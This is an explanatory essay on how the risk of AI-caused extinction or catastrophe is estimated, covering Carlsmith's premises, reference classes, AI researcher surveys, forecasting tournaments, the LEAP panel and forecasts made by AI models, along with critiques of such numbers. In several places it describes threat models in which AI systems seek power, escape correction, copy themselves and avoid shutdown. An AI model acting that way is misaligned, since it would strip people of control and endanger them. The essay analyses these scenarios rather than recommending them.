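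You can see how this happens by changing the three-step example. Suppose each step is equally likely to have a 10% or a 90% chance, but that knowing one tells you nothing about the others. This gives eight equally likely worlds:

| Steps with a 90% chance | Number of worlds | Risk in each |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 | 72.9% |
| Two | 3 | 8.1% |
| One | 3 | 0.9% |
| None | 1 | 0.1% |

The average risk is 12.5%, the same as 50% × 50% × 50%. But the risk is about 8% or less in seven of the eight worlds, and the one dangerous world accounts for nearly three-quarters of the average. Bates concludes that funders should spend more on finding out which kind of world we live in. He thinks the most useful early clue would be whether people could stop an AI that had already gained substantial resources. Self-described experts among the respondents put the chance of stopping such an AI at about one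 in four, while the others thought the odds were roughly even.

Much of the discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk* was about which average to use. Bates's low figure depends on the geometric mean of the odds, which gives very small estimates a lot of influence. In the eight-world example, this mean gives 3.2% instead of 12.5%. One reader asked what justifies averaging over possible worlds this way. Another defended the method as a good default, with exceptions, for combining the forecasts of equally well-informed people.

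Those are different tasks. If you live in one of the eight worlds and don't know which, your chance of catastrophe is 12.5%, even though most of the worlds are safe. The geometric mean might still be a sensible way to combine several people's guesses about a single number. Bates's survey mixes the two tasks by using disagreement between people to represent uncertainty about the world.

Other readers objected that he had kept the chain fixed and varied only the numbers. Bates agreed that the risk of something bad happening because of AI was substantially higher than 1.6%, but he thought allowing for other chains might raise or lower the risk of the particular catastrophe he was estimating. His result also depends on the uncertainties about the steps being fairly independent. If the three steps in the example either all had a 90% chance or all had a 10% chance, the risk would be 72.9% in half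 of the worlds, and safe worlds would no longer be a majority.

### Starting from past cases

Another approach is to ask how often similar things have happened. Zach Freitas-Groff collected groups of past events, called reference classes, that superhuman AGI might belong to. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, measured two things where he could: how often the events led to extinction or something like it, and how large a share of resources the newcomer ended up controlling. These are his weighted averages for a period of fifty years:

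| Reference class | Extinction or similar | Share of resources or similar |
|---|---|---|
| A much more capable species appears | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| Known threats of human extinction, such as asteroids | 0.005% | – |
| Governments and corporations, compared with individuals | – | 20% |
| Earlier inventions | 3.9% | 13.7% (chance of transforming society) |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 30.5% (share of the economy) |
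| Defective products | 2.3% (serious defects) | – |

Each class has an obvious weakness. Humans may have wiped out many large animals, but the causes of biological extinctions may differ from anything an AI would do. Asteroids don't plan, so they may be a poor guide to an agent that does. A recalled car has little in common with a misaligned superintelligence.

No invention has ever caused human extinction, so an estimate based on past inventions depends on what you assume before looking at the record. Freitas-Groff uses a standard starting assumption under which the estimated risk, after *n* harmless inventions, is 0.5 ÷ (*n* + 1). The result also depends on which earlier inventions you judge to have seemed threatening. The risk from the next one is about 4% if you count 12 and about 0.6% if you count 80.

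Freitas-Groff combines the classes in different ways and estimates a chance of AGI causing extinction by 2070 of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with averages from 0.03% to 4%. His estimates of the share of current human resources under AGI control range from 5% to 60%, with averages from 16% to 26%. He calls the exercise rough and intends it as a starting point to adjust in light of arguments like Carlsmith's. The exercise suggests that concern about AI need not rest on speculation alone, and that most of the classes don't support a risk of extinction above 50%.

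The second range is much higher than the first, but dividing one by the other doesn't give the chance that a takeover kills everyone, because a share of resources is not a probability. An AI certain to control a fifth of the economy would get the same score as one with a 20% chance of controlling all of it.

### From takeover to extinction

Carlsmith's fifth premise is that nearly everyone permanently loses power, and his sixth is that this is an existential catastrophe. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) also treats these as two separate claims. The sixth is partly a question of values. Aschenbrenner gave it only 50% because he thought the values of AI systems that escaped correction might be better than ours. None of the six premises is that people die, so the superforecasters' 40% shouldn't be read as a 40% chance that everyone dies.

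To estimate the risk of extinction, you have to replace the sixth premise with the chance that everyone dies if humanity is permanently disempowered. Carlsmith's probabilities for the first five premises multiply to 5.4%. Multiplying that by Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction after a takeover gives about 1.4%. If nearly everyone would die, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, the result stays close to 5.4%. Greenblatt counts deaths over the 300 years after a takeover, so the 1.4% is the chance that humanity loses power by 2070 and dies out as a result, possibly much later.

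The economists Growiec and Prettner arrange the steps differently. They start from the arrival of transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than humans, and write the chance of extinction after that as p(doom|TAI). They expect AI to take over the most important decisions even if no system seizes power, because firms that kept slow human decision-makers would lose to firms that didn't. The takeover then leads to enormous wealth or to disaster, depending on whether the AI shares human goals. A misaligned AI might kill everyone immediately, or much later, after learning something or gaining a new ability.

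With made-up figures of 90% for takeover, 30% for misalignment and 25% for extinction, the risk would be about 7% once such AI existed. Takeover is almost certain in this version, so most of the uncertainty is about the other two steps. This version also covers the possibility that people would simply give AI systems power. Carlsmith largely leaves that out because he counts only power that AI systems seek in ways nobody intended, and one of his reviewers, Ben Levinstein, wanted more attention to it.

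How an AI gains power also affects how many people die. Carlsmith notes that it could rely heavily on peaceful means, such as selling useful goods and services, but that it could also disempower people through widespread destruction or even extinction. Some of the killing would therefore happen during premise 5, before any AI in control had decided whether to spare anyone. Suppose that half of all takeovers were violent, and that everyone died after 45% of those but only 5% of the peaceful ones. The chance of extinction after a takeover would be 25%. If only a fifth were violent, it would be 13%. Carlsmith's 5.4% chance of a takeover would stay the same, but the risk of extinction would fall to 0.7%.

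## Estimating the probability by asking experts and forecasters

Researchers can also ask for the overall probability directly instead of multiplying the probabilities of separate steps. They have asked AI specialists, superforecasters, mixed panels and, more recently, AI models. In one study where everyone answered the same question, the more worried participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the less worried put it at 0.12%. In other studies, estimates differ partly because the questions vary in event, deadline or wording.

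### The surveys of AI researchers

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research organization in Berkeley. Katja Grace says in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she led them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, and appeared in a journal in October 2025.

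For one question, 1,321 people estimated the probability that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question didn't specify a time frame. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high probabilities. If nine people say 5% and one says 95%, the median is 5% but the mean is 14%.

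AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports that the researchers emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in one of six leading venues in 2023. They got 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. The median answer to the extinction question was now 10%, and the mean was 18.3%.

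The median doubled while the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few more people choose the higher figure. In the December 2024 survey, 51% of answers to the three versions of the question were 10% or higher, so a slightly less worried sample would have produced a lower median.

Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that the researchers' median answer was 10%, with a quarter answering 1% or less and a quarter answering 25% or more. Hanania concludes that the field can't agree on anything. The researchers don't agree on a number, but at least three-quarters of them answered 1% or more, which is a lot for an event this bad.

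Earlier surveys asked about extinction differently. Researchers had to assume that machines could already do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divide 100% among outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad, such as human extinction. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that the median for the worst outcome was 5% in 2016 and 2% in a 2019 survey by another team. These estimates are conditional on that assumption, so they don't show that concern rose from 2% to 10% between 2019 and 2024.

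Most of the researchers who worry about extinction are not pessimists overall. In 2023, 68% of the researchers surveyed thought good outcomes from such machines were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of them gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among those who thought bad outcomes were more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

### How the wording changes the answer

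Grace and colleagues used three versions of the extinction question in 2023 and gave each to different people:

| What might cause extinction or similar disempowerment | Deadline | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future advances in AI | None | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future advances in AI | 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | None | 10% | 19.4% |

The last version's median was twice that of the other version without a deadline. It should have been lower, because losing control of AI is only one way that advances in AI could lead to extinction. Nobody saw both versions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the result suggests that people find a catastrophe more likely when the question describes how it might happen.

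The last version had no deadline, which might explain why it got higher answers than the 100-year version. A commenter on *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* raised this possibility, but thought it far-fetched that much of the risk lay more than a century away.

In 2023, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question. Wording affects estimates of dates even more. In December 2024, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, and a 50% chance that machines could automate every occupation by 2098. Portfolio reports that the researchers behind the survey don't know why the gap is so large.

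Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He particularly objected to questions in which people had to assume that machines would outperform humans at every task. The three versions in the table don't include that assumption, so this objection doesn't explain their results. His broader complaint, that asking about extinction makes it seem like a serious possibility, may still apply to them.

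When a survey doesn't mention extinction, few researchers name it as their main concern. Portfolio cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk in reply to an open question about their main concern. That is compatible with a median of 10%, because someone can think extinction fairly likely and still worry more about something else. Even in AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, 83% of researchers thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals.

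### Who answers

About nine in ten of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in December 2024 did not reply. If worried people are more likely to reply, the survey overstates how worried researchers are. In the 2023 survey, reported in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, about 40% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. In a discussion of that paper, Paul Christiano calculated that the true share would be about 20% if worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as the rest. On the same assumption, the 51% in the later survey would become about 26%.

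Nobody knows whether worried researchers are more likely to answer, let alone three times as likely. Dietterich is one example of a sceptic who refused to take part. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. That would affect the predicted dates and could raise or lower the estimate of risk.

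The survey probably also includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the venues AI Impacts used to find researchers. This matters if company researchers hold different views. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers about explosive growth in AI's abilities.

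Some current and former AI company staff have given much higher figures than the survey's median. In videos that Palisade Research released in 2026, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more and called that absurdly high. Palisade found its speakers through its own contacts and admits they are not representative, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

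Self-selected groups can give estimates far from the average. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people who attended an event about AI risk at Harvard. Before the event, their mean estimate was 50.5%, three times the mean among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023. The Harvard attendees answered a slightly different question more than two years later, but the paper also gives self-selection as a likely reason for the gap.

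### Why AI experts disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, investigated the beliefs behind these estimates. He emailed 1,090 people with machine-learning experience, most of whom had written conference papers, and 111 took part. About two-thirds of the participants were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety. They rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale.

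Their answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch off a misbehaving system, and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. People in the other cluster saw advanced AI as an agent that might escape control. They expected it to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and they thought researchers should worry about catastrophe. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the early steps of the power-seeking argument, which come before the question of whether an AI in control would spare people.

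Many of the experts didn't know the argument well. Field reports that 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name, while 21% knew it well or fairly well. (In his abstract, he writes that only 21% had heard of it, which doesn't match his results.) Experts who knew more tended to be more concerned. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

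Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it. His data give this only weak support. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that people overstate catastrophic risk was only 0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. The causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample had taken part in a fellowship on AI safety.

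Field also gave each participant one of four short readings at random and then asked for their views again. Three were warnings about dangerous technology, including an excerpt by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. This is slight evidence against the idea that sceptics merely haven't heard the arguments, though the readings took less than five minutes and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey.

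### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, giving participants several months to change one another's minds. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, other risks or forecasting-related subjects, according to a summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. They went through four stages, working alone at first and later in teams, and the organizers rewarded them for both accuracy and persuasive arguments.

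The tournament used two events with exact thresholds. Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left alive. A catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humanity died within five years. These were the median estimates of the chance that AI would cause each by 2100:

| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe | 2.1% | 12% |

The estimates depend heavily on which event is being forecast. The AI experts thought a catastrophe four times as likely as extinction, and the superforecasters thought it more than five times as likely. The AI experts' probability of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters', and their probability of a catastrophe was about six times as high. Months of discussion, with rewards for persuasion, brought the two groups' estimates only slightly closer together.

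The AI experts may not be typical of their field, because the tournament took several months and people who consider extinction an important subject were more likely to enter. The superforecasters had no track record on questions about 2100.

### When the two sides worked together

The Forecasting Research Institute then ran a smaller project with 22 people, divided into two groups with strongly opposed views. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, gave a median chance of 20% that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave a median of 0.12%.

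An existential catastrophe here meant extinction, or a collapse to a tiny population or economy from which humanity did not recover. A takeover that left many people alive in a growing economy would not count. Someone who shares Greenblatt's view of takeover would therefore give a lower probability of existential catastrophe than of AI seizing power. To check that the definition wasn't creating the disagreement, the organizers also asked about the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years. The gap remained large, with the concerned group giving 32% and the sceptics 1%.

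Participants read and discussed each other's arguments and looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds. A crux had to have an answer by 2030 to be useful soon. One of the best was whether an independent organization such as METR would find that AI systems could copy themselves, gather resources and avoid being switched off.

Neither group moved much towards the other during the project. The participants estimated that learning the answer to one of the best cruxes would narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point on average. News from the next few years would do little to settle the dispute, because the two sides did not disagree mainly about what would happen in those years.

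The two groups were much closer about the distant future. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. This question covers more outcomes as well as more time, so it is hard to say how much of the agreement comes from the extra time. But many sceptics evidently thought AI could do harm. They expected the world to change slowly and people to adapt as it did, whereas the concerned group thought AI might become far more capable than people before anyone could adapt.

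### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the panel's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Forecasters estimated the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period, or over 800 million people at today's population.

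The median expert put the probability at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The panel also gave estimates for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
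| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute says rapid progress raises the risk roughly fivefold. This is correct for 2050 and 2100, but the estimate for 2030 rises more than twelvefold.

Estimates were much higher for a much smaller disaster. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure.

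Some forecasters thought smaller disasters would lead governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity. A commenter on Hanania's essay points out that optimistic forecasters may already be counting on governments to restrict AI. If so, low estimates like the 2% can't show that restrictions are unnecessary.

The experts also estimated the chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause, including wars and pandemics, at 4.2% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, about twice their figures for AI alone. The median expert attributed two-thirds of the risk this century to AI in the rapid scenario and roughly 30% in the slow one. Those who gave AI a larger share argued that it would play a part in almost every kind of catastrophe, so some of the disagreement is about which catastrophes count as caused by AI.

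### Asking AI models

In September 2026, the institute began asking AI models similar questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard of the models' forecasts. AIRO uses the four eligible models that score highest on an index of AI capabilities, with no more than one from each model family. At launch, these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic.

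The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) takes the median of forecasts from four AI models. According to the project page, each model searches the web, chooses what to read, and submits its probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. The models forecast catastrophes, human disempowerment and smaller harms, and estimate how the risk would change if AI progressed faster than expected.

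The dashboard runs weekly, so its figures can change with the news or when a new model replaces an old one. The first published forecasts date from 10 September, the day before launch. Here are those for an AI-caused catastrophe, beside the LEAP experts' medians:

| Deadline | AIRO | LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | – |
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

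The models' estimates were somewhat higher than the experts' for the next few years and two to three times as high for the longer term. For 2050, Opus 5 gave 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%. Since the median of all four models was 6%, the other two must have been between 4.5% and 7.5%. Opus 5 was therefore much closer to the human experts than to the other models. If the three higher models shared an error, the median would not show it.

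The institute takes the models seriously because they have been accurate on other forecasting questions. But the four models' forecasts aren't independent, because the models come from two companies, were trained on much of the same writing, and can look up existing forecasts, including LEAP's.

A much larger test has the same problem. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers AI Impacts' extinction question five times each. Their typical answer was about 10%, the same as the median answer from human researchers in December 2024. Kauk warns that the models' answers probably reflect their training data, which includes published expert surveys, and choices their developers made in training. The match is therefore little evidence that either group is right.

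### Which estimates can be compared

The table brings the main estimates together. "Catastrophe" means that AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| Event | Deadline | Group | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | AI researchers, 2023 | 5% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | AI researchers, December 2024 | 10% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 241 language models, 2026 | About 10% |
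| Extinction | 2100 | Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% |
| Extinction | 2100 | AI experts, 2022 | 3% |
| Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | 2100 | Sceptics in the adversarial collaboration | 0.12% |
| Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | 2100 | Concerned group in the adversarial collaboration | 20% |
| Catastrophe | 2100 | Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.1% |
| Catastrophe | 2100 | AI experts, 2022 | 12% |
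| Catastrophe | 2100 | LEAP experts, 2026 | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 2100 | AIRO's four models, 2026 | 12.3% |
| Catastrophe | 2050 | LEAP experts, 2026 | 2% |
| Catastrophe | 2050 | AIRO's four models, 2026 | 6% |
| Catastrophe | 2030 | LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.3% |
| Catastrophe | 2030 | AIRO's four models, 2026 | 0.47% |

Rows with the same event and deadline can be compared directly, as long as you account for who answered. The experts' estimate of the probability of a catastrophe by 2100 was 12% in 2022 and 5% in 2026, but the institute had recruited different people, so the drop doesn't show that experts became less worried.

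Some rows with different events can also be compared, because one event includes the other. Extinction or collapse must be at least as likely as extinction alone, yet the sceptics gave the wider event 0.12%, while the tournament's superforecasters gave extinction alone 0.38%. This is probably because the institute chose the sceptics for their low estimates, just as it chose the concerned group for their high ones. Neither group's figure is a good guide to what superforecasters or experts in general believe.

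The same reasoning applies to Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of human extinction within a decade, which the Los Angeles Times examined in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). If AI killed everyone by 2036, that would almost certainly count as a catastrophe by 2050, and the median LEAP expert gave such a catastrophe a 2% chance. Hubinger's number is at least five times higher for a narrower event with an earlier deadline, so he and the median expert really do disagree.

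By contrast, someone could consistently give both AI Impacts' 10% and LEAP's 5% by 2100. Disempowerment and mass death can each happen without the other, and AI Impacts' question also covers the years after 2100.

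## How far the estimates can be trusted

If people are still alive in September 2036, that won't prove Hubinger wrong, because something with a 10% chance of happening usually doesn't happen. If everyone is dead, nobody will be left to assess his estimate. The neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton recently told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable" but, according to Harford, added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

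In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on such figures. They republished the essay in October 2026, when p(doom) was influencing public debate more than ever. They object to using extinction estimates to justify policies such as restricting AI development, because a government that limits people's freedom owes them reasons they could reasonably accept. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel.

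### What a probability can rest on

Narayanan and Kapoor describe three ways a forecaster could convince someone who doubts a probability estimate. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do when they estimate a driver's risk of an accident. The second is to use a model that people have good reason to trust. For example, scientists can estimate how rare giant asteroid impacts are from the thousands of small ones they have observed, even though nobody has seen a giant one. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. The third way is to use judgment and ask people to trust it because of the forecaster's track record.

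Physicists once used a model to rule out an existential risk from a new technology. In 1942, scientists on what became the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, they calculated that the atmosphere would lose energy faster than the reaction could release it.

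Narayanan and Kapoor think we have neither comparable past cases nor a trustworthy model for estimating the risk of human extinction from AI. We can't learn from animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution or deadly accidents whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. Some researchers estimate how much computing power AGI would need by comparing it with the human brain, but that doesn't address whether people could control it either. Carlsmith's calculation isn't a validated model, because its inputs are judgments.

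Even a good model can't remove the need for judgment. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) points out that a risk assessment gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that its main argument is correct. Suppose a model puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the model is badly wrong, and if it is, the risk is one in 1,000. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the model's estimate. Someone has to judge how likely the model is to be wrong, because its estimate doesn't account for that possibility. Estimates of asteroid risk therefore depend on judgment too, though far less than estimates of AI risk do.

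Judgments about AI also differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. A quarter of the superforecasters gave 1% or more, and the lowest quarter gave figures close to zero.

### Scoring forecasts of rare events

A track record might show whose judgment to trust. Forecasters usually measure accuracy with a scoring rule. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened, so a perfect score is 0 and worse scores are more negative. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better.

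Suppose Ana and Ben answer the same 1,000 questions about unrelated events that each have a true chance of 0.1%. Ana always says 0.1% and Ben always says 1%. If one event happens, as we would expect on average, their total scores are:

| Scoring rule | Ana (0.1%) | Ben (1%) | Ana's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | −7.9 | −14.6 | 6.7 |
| Brier | 0.999 | 1.080 | 0.081 |

Ben has overestimated the risk tenfold on every question. The Brier score penalizes this about as much as saying 60% instead of 70% for a single everyday event that then happens. The logarithmic score penalizes it as much as about 44 such mistakes. A forecaster who is slightly better on ordinary questions could easily make up the difference.

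With fewer questions, luck matters more. If Ana and Ben answered only 100, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one of the events happened, in which case Ben would have the better logarithmic score.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point by comparing a perfect forecaster with one who is equally good but never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that, if the events' true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the perfect forecaster would score higher under the logarithmic rule, and about a trillion under the Brier rule. But Narayanan and Kapoor assume that the two forecasters predict different events. If both answered the same questions, luck would cancel out wherever the true probability was at least 1%, because their forecasts would be identical, and roughly 100,000 questions would be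 enough under either rule.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call overestimates of rare risks undetectable. Over their 1,000 questions, Ana has about a 98% chance of beating Ben on the logarithmic score. But no forecaster has answered 1,000 questions about rare events that resemble extinction by AI, so the difficulty is still the lack of comparable cases.

The logarithmic score might also encourage high estimates. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that it "harshly penalizes" a forecaster who gives a tiny probability to something that then happens. The penalty for saying 0% is infinite. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that unsure forecasters therefore do best to answer near the top of their range. Someone who thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% should report the average, about 0.5%. But this person should also use 0.5% for a bet, so reporting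 it doesn't exaggerate the risk. The penalty also couldn't be applied after extinction, because no one would be left to score the forecast.

Because the answers would not be known for a long time, the tournament's organizers rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this method has worked as well as ordinary scoring in some settings, such as predicting the effects of COVID-19 policies. But now that the tournament's medians are public, future participants could score well by forecasting close to them, whether or not the medians are accurate.

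### Why people use numbers anyway

*In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, supports giving probabilities to events that happen only once. Alexander argues that everyone already calls such events likely or unlikely, and that a percentage expresses the same judgment more clearly. In his example, experts think people are very unlikely to reach Pluto by 2050 and also very unlikely to reach the Andromeda Galaxy, though the second trip is far less likely. Giving a percentage also doesn't imply that you have much evidence. You can give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads because you know it is fair, or because you know it is biased but not which way.

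Alexander adds that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. The 50% figure depends on how you divide the possibilities, since someone equally ignorant about three outcomes could give each a third. But Alexander doesn't think anyone is that ignorant. We know, for example, that most technologies haven't destroyed the world. His own estimate was a 20% chance that AI would destroy all humans before 2100.

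Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander that one-off events can have probabilities, but they think these particular numbers are too poorly supported for policy. They also doubt that numbers communicate well. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, which they consider far too high for an optimist. But words are no clearer. *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments* cites research in which people interpreted "possible" so differently that the middle half of their answers covered as much as 43 percentage points.

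In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, a Metaculus employee who had worked at the Forecasting Research Institute pointed out that they too make a prediction when they say that restricting AI would probably increase existential risk, and asked how large an increase they expect. Narayanan and Kapoor can't claim that nobody knows enough to estimate the risk and also be confident about which policies would raise it.

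Numbers also make contradictions easier to find, including one in the reply itself. In its example, someone puts the risk at one in a million, but would raise that to one in 1,000 after an AI-assisted cyberattack that shut down the US power grid for a day. The person gives such an attack a 1% chance. But a 1% chance of a one in 1,000 risk is already one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. Nobody could have noticed the contradiction if the person had only called the risk "negligible" and the attack "unlikely".

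Policymakers also have to decide what to do whether or not they have a good estimate. Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and remove a tenth of the risk of a disaster that would do $100 trillion of damage. The rule is worth its cost if the risk is above 0.1%. A government that rejects the rule because nobody can measure the risk is acting as if the risk were below 0.1%. It doesn't need a precise estimate, because the rule is worth its cost whether the risk is 0.5% or 20%.

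This works less well when the possible harm is extinction. If the damage were a thousand times greater, the rule would be worthwhile at a risk of one in a million, and almost any costly policy could pass the test. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward is enough reason to believe in God. They prefer policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. A reader asked whether policies should also work well if the risk is high, which their essay doesn't address.

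Another possible answer is to forecast smaller harms. Harford notes that AIRO's models also predict losses of a thousand lives or a billion pounds, and people can check those predictions against events. But titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, objects that trends in deaths from present AI systems are little evidence about future systems. Small asteroids are useful evidence about large ones because both obey the same physics, whereas a self-driving car accident isn't much evidence about a takeover. Forecasts of smaller harms can still show whether a forecaster understands how companies and governments respond when AI goes wrong, which matters for several steps of the argument.

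### What forecasters got wrong

Forecasters do have a record on AI progress. In 2022, participants in the tournament estimated how well AI would do on several tests. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
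|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four results depend on how fast AI improves, so one mistake about that could explain every row.

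The superforecasters were too optimistic about at least one technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Domain experts had expected $3.50. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individually, neither superforecasters nor experts beat a simple forecast that nothing would change.

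Other contests showed the same pattern for AI. From 2021 to 2023, the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran contests in forecasting how AI would do on tests. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that superforecasters underestimated progress the most. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, but superforecasters' estimates were still too low.

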